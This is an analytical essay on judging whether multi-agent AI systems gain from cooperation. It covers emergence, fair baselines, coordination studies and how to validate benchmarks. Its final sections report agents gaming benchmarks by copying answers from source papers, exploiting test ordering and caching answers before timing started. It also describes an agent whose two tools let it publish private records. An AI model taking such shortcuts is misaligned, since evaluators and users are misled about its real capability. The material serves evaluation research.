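The mass of a heap of bricks meets all four. A property that fails any of them is *emergent* in Wimsatt's sense, because it depends on how the parts are organised. His example in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts oscillates by itself, but engineers can calculate the circuit's frequency from the properties of its parts, so this is emergence in the weak sense.

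The repair agent's ability easily passes Wimsatt's test. If the software ran the tests before applying the patch, the agent would have the same parts, but the tests would check the old program and their result would be worthless. However, the reordered agent's failure also depends on how its parts are organised. Passing Wimsatt's test therefore shows that organisation matters, but a further comparison is needed to find out whether it helps.

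Wimsatt also borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between *composed* and *evolved* systems. An engineer can fully describe the parts of a composed system, such as a circuit, by studying each one in isolation. The parts of an evolved system have developed together and may be hard even to identify. An agent that combines one company's model with another's harness is close to a composed system. It becomes more like an evolved one if a company trains the model to work with a particular harness, as OpenAI says it does with retained reasoning. We then learn less about what the parts will do together by testing them separately.

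### A stricter standard

For emergence, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require more than dependence on organisation. They object to calling any sudden or surprising rise in a model's score "emergence". In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Beyond such a jump, they want evidence that the network has reorganised itself so that a few higher-level variables predict what it will do, whatever the finer details, just as physicists can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as pressure without following each molecule.

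OthelloGPT may be an example. Researchers trained this network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. If the network uses that representation to work out legal moves, the state of the board is a simpler variable of the right sort. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unproven, because the evidence that the network uses the representation is weak and a later study described the network's workings as a large "bag of heuristics".

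This standard is particularly hard to meet for systems that people assemble. A program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last piece, and then its performance jumps. Krakauer and colleagues say this jump is not emergence.

For the repair agent to meet the standard, someone would have to find a few variables that predicted whether a repair would succeed, regardless of the exact text in the agent's memory. The number of failing tests and the share of relevant files already read might be candidates. Finding such variables would help engineers, but failing to find them would not show that the agent can't repair software. Krakauer and colleagues call a pocket calculator capable even though engineers designed all its functions. Their standard concerns the kind of process that produces a capability, so a system can fail to meet it and still have the capability.

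### Five attempts and a perfect checker

To find out whether cooperation helps, one needs to know what the same agents would achieve without it. Suppose each of five agents solves a task 30% of the time, independently of the others, and a perfect checker picks out a correct solution whenever there is one. The group fails only if all five agents fail, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A team that discusses and divides up the work and solves 83% of tasks has therefore gained nothing from cooperating, although it looks almost three times as good as one agent. In Wimsatt's terms, the 83% is close to an aggregate, because he allows parts to combine by operations other than addition, including the logical "or", and this team succeeds if any of its agents does.

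The result depends heavily on how the attempts combine. If the job had five separate pieces and each agent had to succeed at one, the same agents would complete it about 0.2% of the time. If at least three agents had to agree on the right answer, the group would succeed 16% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the group submits the first solution it accepts. Each attempt has a 27% chance of producing an accepted correct solution and a 7% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. Over five attempts, the group submits a correct solution 69% of the time, a wrong one 18% of the time, and nothing otherwise. A team that used the same checker and solved 75% would have gained something from cooperating. If the team had a better checker than the separate agents, though, the comparison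 might measure only the difference between the checkers.

Agents also tend to fail on the same tasks, especially if they use the same model. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 30%, but five attempts now solve only about 49%, because no number of attempts helps with the impossible half. A team that solved 83% of these tasks would be doing something the separate agents can't. Researchers should therefore run the independent attempts on the actual tasks instead of calculating the baseline from an average. (Cooperation could also beat the 83% in the original example, if the agents used one another's failures to choose different approaches.)

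The team and the baseline must also use the same amount of computation. Agents that read one another's messages use more than agents working separately. If a team of five uses as much computation as ten separate attempts, the fair baseline is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so a team that solved 90% would beat five separate agents but do worse than ten attempts using the same computation. Another fair baseline is a single agent given all of that computation, since one long attempt might do better than ten short ones.

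### Ten agents guessing a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs of coordination in a game where having everyone do the same thing doesn't help. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose ten agents have a target of 65. If they all say 6, the total is too low, and if they all switch to 7, it is too high. They will go back and forth until some change their numbers while others don't.

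Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the game instructions. The second also included a persona for each agent, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third added to the second an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

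Vₜ is the group's error in round *t*, the difference between its total and the target. Xₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess minus an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the *mutual information* between A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If S is positive, the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess carries separately. If several agents' guesses carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, so the measure can miss real structure.

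Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data. Some shuffles swapped guesses between agents, which removed any stable roles. Others shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's habits but removed coordination between them.

Only about 3.5% of groups differed from the shuffled data at the usual 5% level, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. But when Riedl combined the tests from all the groups, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The evidence must therefore come from a slight tendency across many groups, or from some flaw in the shuffled comparison, rather than from a few clearly coordinated groups. The tendency also appeared with all three prompts in further checks that corrected for statistical bias.

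The guesses of three agents taken together reliably predicted the group's next error only with the third prompt. Even then, they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, so Riedl found alignment between pairs but no sign of a structure that needed all three.

None of this significantly raised the groups' success rates, which were similar with all three prompts. Groups did better when their agents both shared information and contributed different information (p = 0.014), which is some indirect evidence of a benefit. But in 7,150 preliminary runs, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. A single agent could win this game easily by halving the range after each reply. Riedl says the study doesn't try to show that teams beat individuals. The results show that a group can be organised without being better at its task than a single agent.

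### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the *Independent* structure, agents work separately and software joins their outputs. In the *Centralized* structure, an orchestrator agent directs the others and checks their work. In the *Decentralized* structure, agents debate as equals. A fourth structure combines the last two. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

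The table gives the single agent's score on four of the six benchmarks, and each team's relative difference from that score. On the financial tasks, for example, +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
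| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Kim and colleagues think these differences depend mainly on whether a task divides naturally. Agents working on a financial question can look into regulations, news and company filings at the same time. To make a wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, arranges the blocks and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

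The web research results show why a study needs both comparisons. Agents that debated did far better than agents that worked separately but only slightly better than a single agent, so communication mostly made up for the harm done by splitting up the work. In financial analysis, by contrast, separate agents that didn't communicate achieved about 70% of the centralized team's improvement over a single agent.

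The Independent teams resemble the baseline of five attempts and a checker, but their software didn't compare the outputs, vote on them or pick the best. If a single agent had the same 34.9% chance on every financial task, three full attempts with a perfect checker would solve 72% of them, more than the centralized team did. Financial tasks vary in difficulty and nobody has a perfect checker for them, so the real figure would be lower. Still, the study doesn't show whether the centralized team did better than a good method of choosing among separate answers would have.

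The budgets weren't perfectly equal either. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but the team overhead they measured still ranged from 58% for Independent to 515% for the combined structure. They used only 20 tasks per combination on two software benchmarks, so one task could change a score by five points.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, and they are easy to mistake for ratios of failure rates. When Kim and colleagues compared how often teams and single agents failed, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

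The theoretical paper *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the larger figures with its own formula for failure rates. It derives that if the combined output of *n* agents fails whenever any one of them makes an undetected error, the group can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The limit is sound for such a group, but the 17.2 doesn't test it because that figure isn't a ratio of failure rates.

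Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which team structure would suit a task. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of combinations not used to fit it, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting how well that structure will perform.

### From the parts to the whole

In the Minecraft tests, models that planned fairly well alone failed much more often in teams. So we can't safely infer from a system's failure that its parts lack the abilities it needs, or from good parts that the system will work well.

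People often test a part by giving it an isolated piece of a larger job, which removes the work of finding that piece. This issue arose in a 2026 dispute that the security company AISLE began over how small models compare with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a small model recognises a security flaw in 95% of the short extracts that contain one, and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. It will look excellent if it is shown only the right extract. Given a program of 1,000 extracts with a single flaw, it will probably find the flaw but also raise about 50 false alarms. Someone then has to work out which alarm is real. A larger system might do this by trying to exploit each suspected flaw, and the small model could be a good component of that system. But the test with one extract would not have shown that such a system works.

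In the experiment from Anthropic's enzyme preprint, one model noticed the repeated sequences far less often when it had to find the DNA in files. Systems must also pass results from one step to the next, and small errors can compound over many steps.

Safety doesn't reliably carry over from parts to wholes either. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads customer records and another that posts messages on a public website. Someone who tested each tool separately might reasonably call both safe, because the first shows nothing to outsiders and the second has no access to private data. But an agent with both can publish the customer records. In an extreme case, an inspector could confirm that every logic gate in a computer worked correctly and still not know whether the program running on it was malicious.

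A system may be safer if its parts are capable enough to foresee what the whole will do. For example, a model that understood where the records were going could refuse to post them. Simple, well-defined connections between a small number of parts also make surprises less likely. These are reasons to hope that a particular system is safe, but someone still has to test it, including combinations of tools that nobody intended.

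### A sequence of tests

Suppose a company claims that its team of five repair agents solves more software faults by cooperating than the same agents would separately. Researchers could test this in five steps:

1. **Write down the claim and its boundary.** This means naming the model, the harness, the kinds of fault, the budget and any human help.
2. **Use held-out tasks**, which neither the model nor the designers of the harness saw during development.
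3. **Replace components one at a time.** For example, the researchers could give each agent messages from a team that was working on a different fault. If the score stays the same, the content of the messages probably didn't matter.
4. **Run matched baselines on the same tasks.** These should include one agent with the whole budget, and separate attempts with the same total budget and the same checker.
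5. **Check how the successful runs succeeded**, by comparing their logs with what the claim says the team can do.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) proposes recording the results claim by claim, each with its evidence, a verdict and the boundary within which the verdict holds. The verdict can be "supported", "unsupported", "unresolved" or "not evaluated". "Unresolved" means that the experiment can't distinguish between the possible explanations, so it doesn't count as weak support.

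Alzahrani tried this on an investment agent that had no language model and chose portfolios in a simulated market. The market switched between growth, stagnation and crisis. One component of the agent estimated which condition the market was in, and another generated possible future returns for each condition. Because the simulation recorded the true condition, Alzahrani could replace a component with a perfect version of itself, which is rarely possible with real data.

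Bypassing the generator and using clean data from the same market conditions raised the agent's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) from 0.465 to 1.141, which located a weakness. Giving the generator perfect information about the market's condition made no detectable difference. Alzahrani did not conclude that estimating the condition was unimportant, because the generator passed on only 29% of the difference in average returns between growth and crisis and so might have wasted better information. The verdict was "unresolved". Similarly, giving the five repair agents a perfect plan might change nothing because they ignore plans, which would not show that planning doesn't matter.

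A test can also be too narrow to reveal an improvement. When a policy could only switch between two portfolios, perfect knowledge of the market's condition raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.07, give or take 0.08. When it could use a different portfolio for each condition, the gain was 0.28, with the same margin. A test of the repair team would have this problem if a single agent could fix each fault in one step, because cooperation could not help. The reasoning about null results applies elsewhere, but the numbers may not, because Alzahrani studied only one purpose-built agent.

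The fifth step needs as much care as the others. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term *protocol validity* for the requirement that an agent can't score well without the capability in question. They check a run for a shortcut that the test left open, evidence that the agent used it, and credit that the agent received as a result. All three matter because an agent may read a hidden answer file and then not use it. To measure the effect of the shortcut, they subtract the agent's score without it from its score with it.

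They examined logs of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, using a language model as the judge. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, they found misleading credit or a related fault in 331 of 494 passing runs (67%), mostly because agents had found the source papers and copied the answers. On most of the other benchmarks the rate was below 11%, and on five it was zero. For some benchmarks they chose runs that already looked suspicious, so these rates don't show how common the problem is in general. The judge also missed 9 of 38 copied answers in a hand-labelled sample.

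Some shortcuts look normal in the finished work. In one test, an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which others, and the test happened to list causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. In a speed test, an agent stored its answers during the warm-up and looked them up once the timing started. Storing results is normal programming practice, so a reader would have to know how the test worked to see that the score no longer measured the method's speed.

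An agent that uses a shortcut may still have some capability. The agents that copied from source papers had found the right papers, often after a long search, which could make them useful to a company that wanted a literature-search tool. In Alzahrani's terms, the claim that they can answer research questions by their own analysis would be "unsupported" by those runs, but the claim that they can find answers when someone has published them would be "supported".
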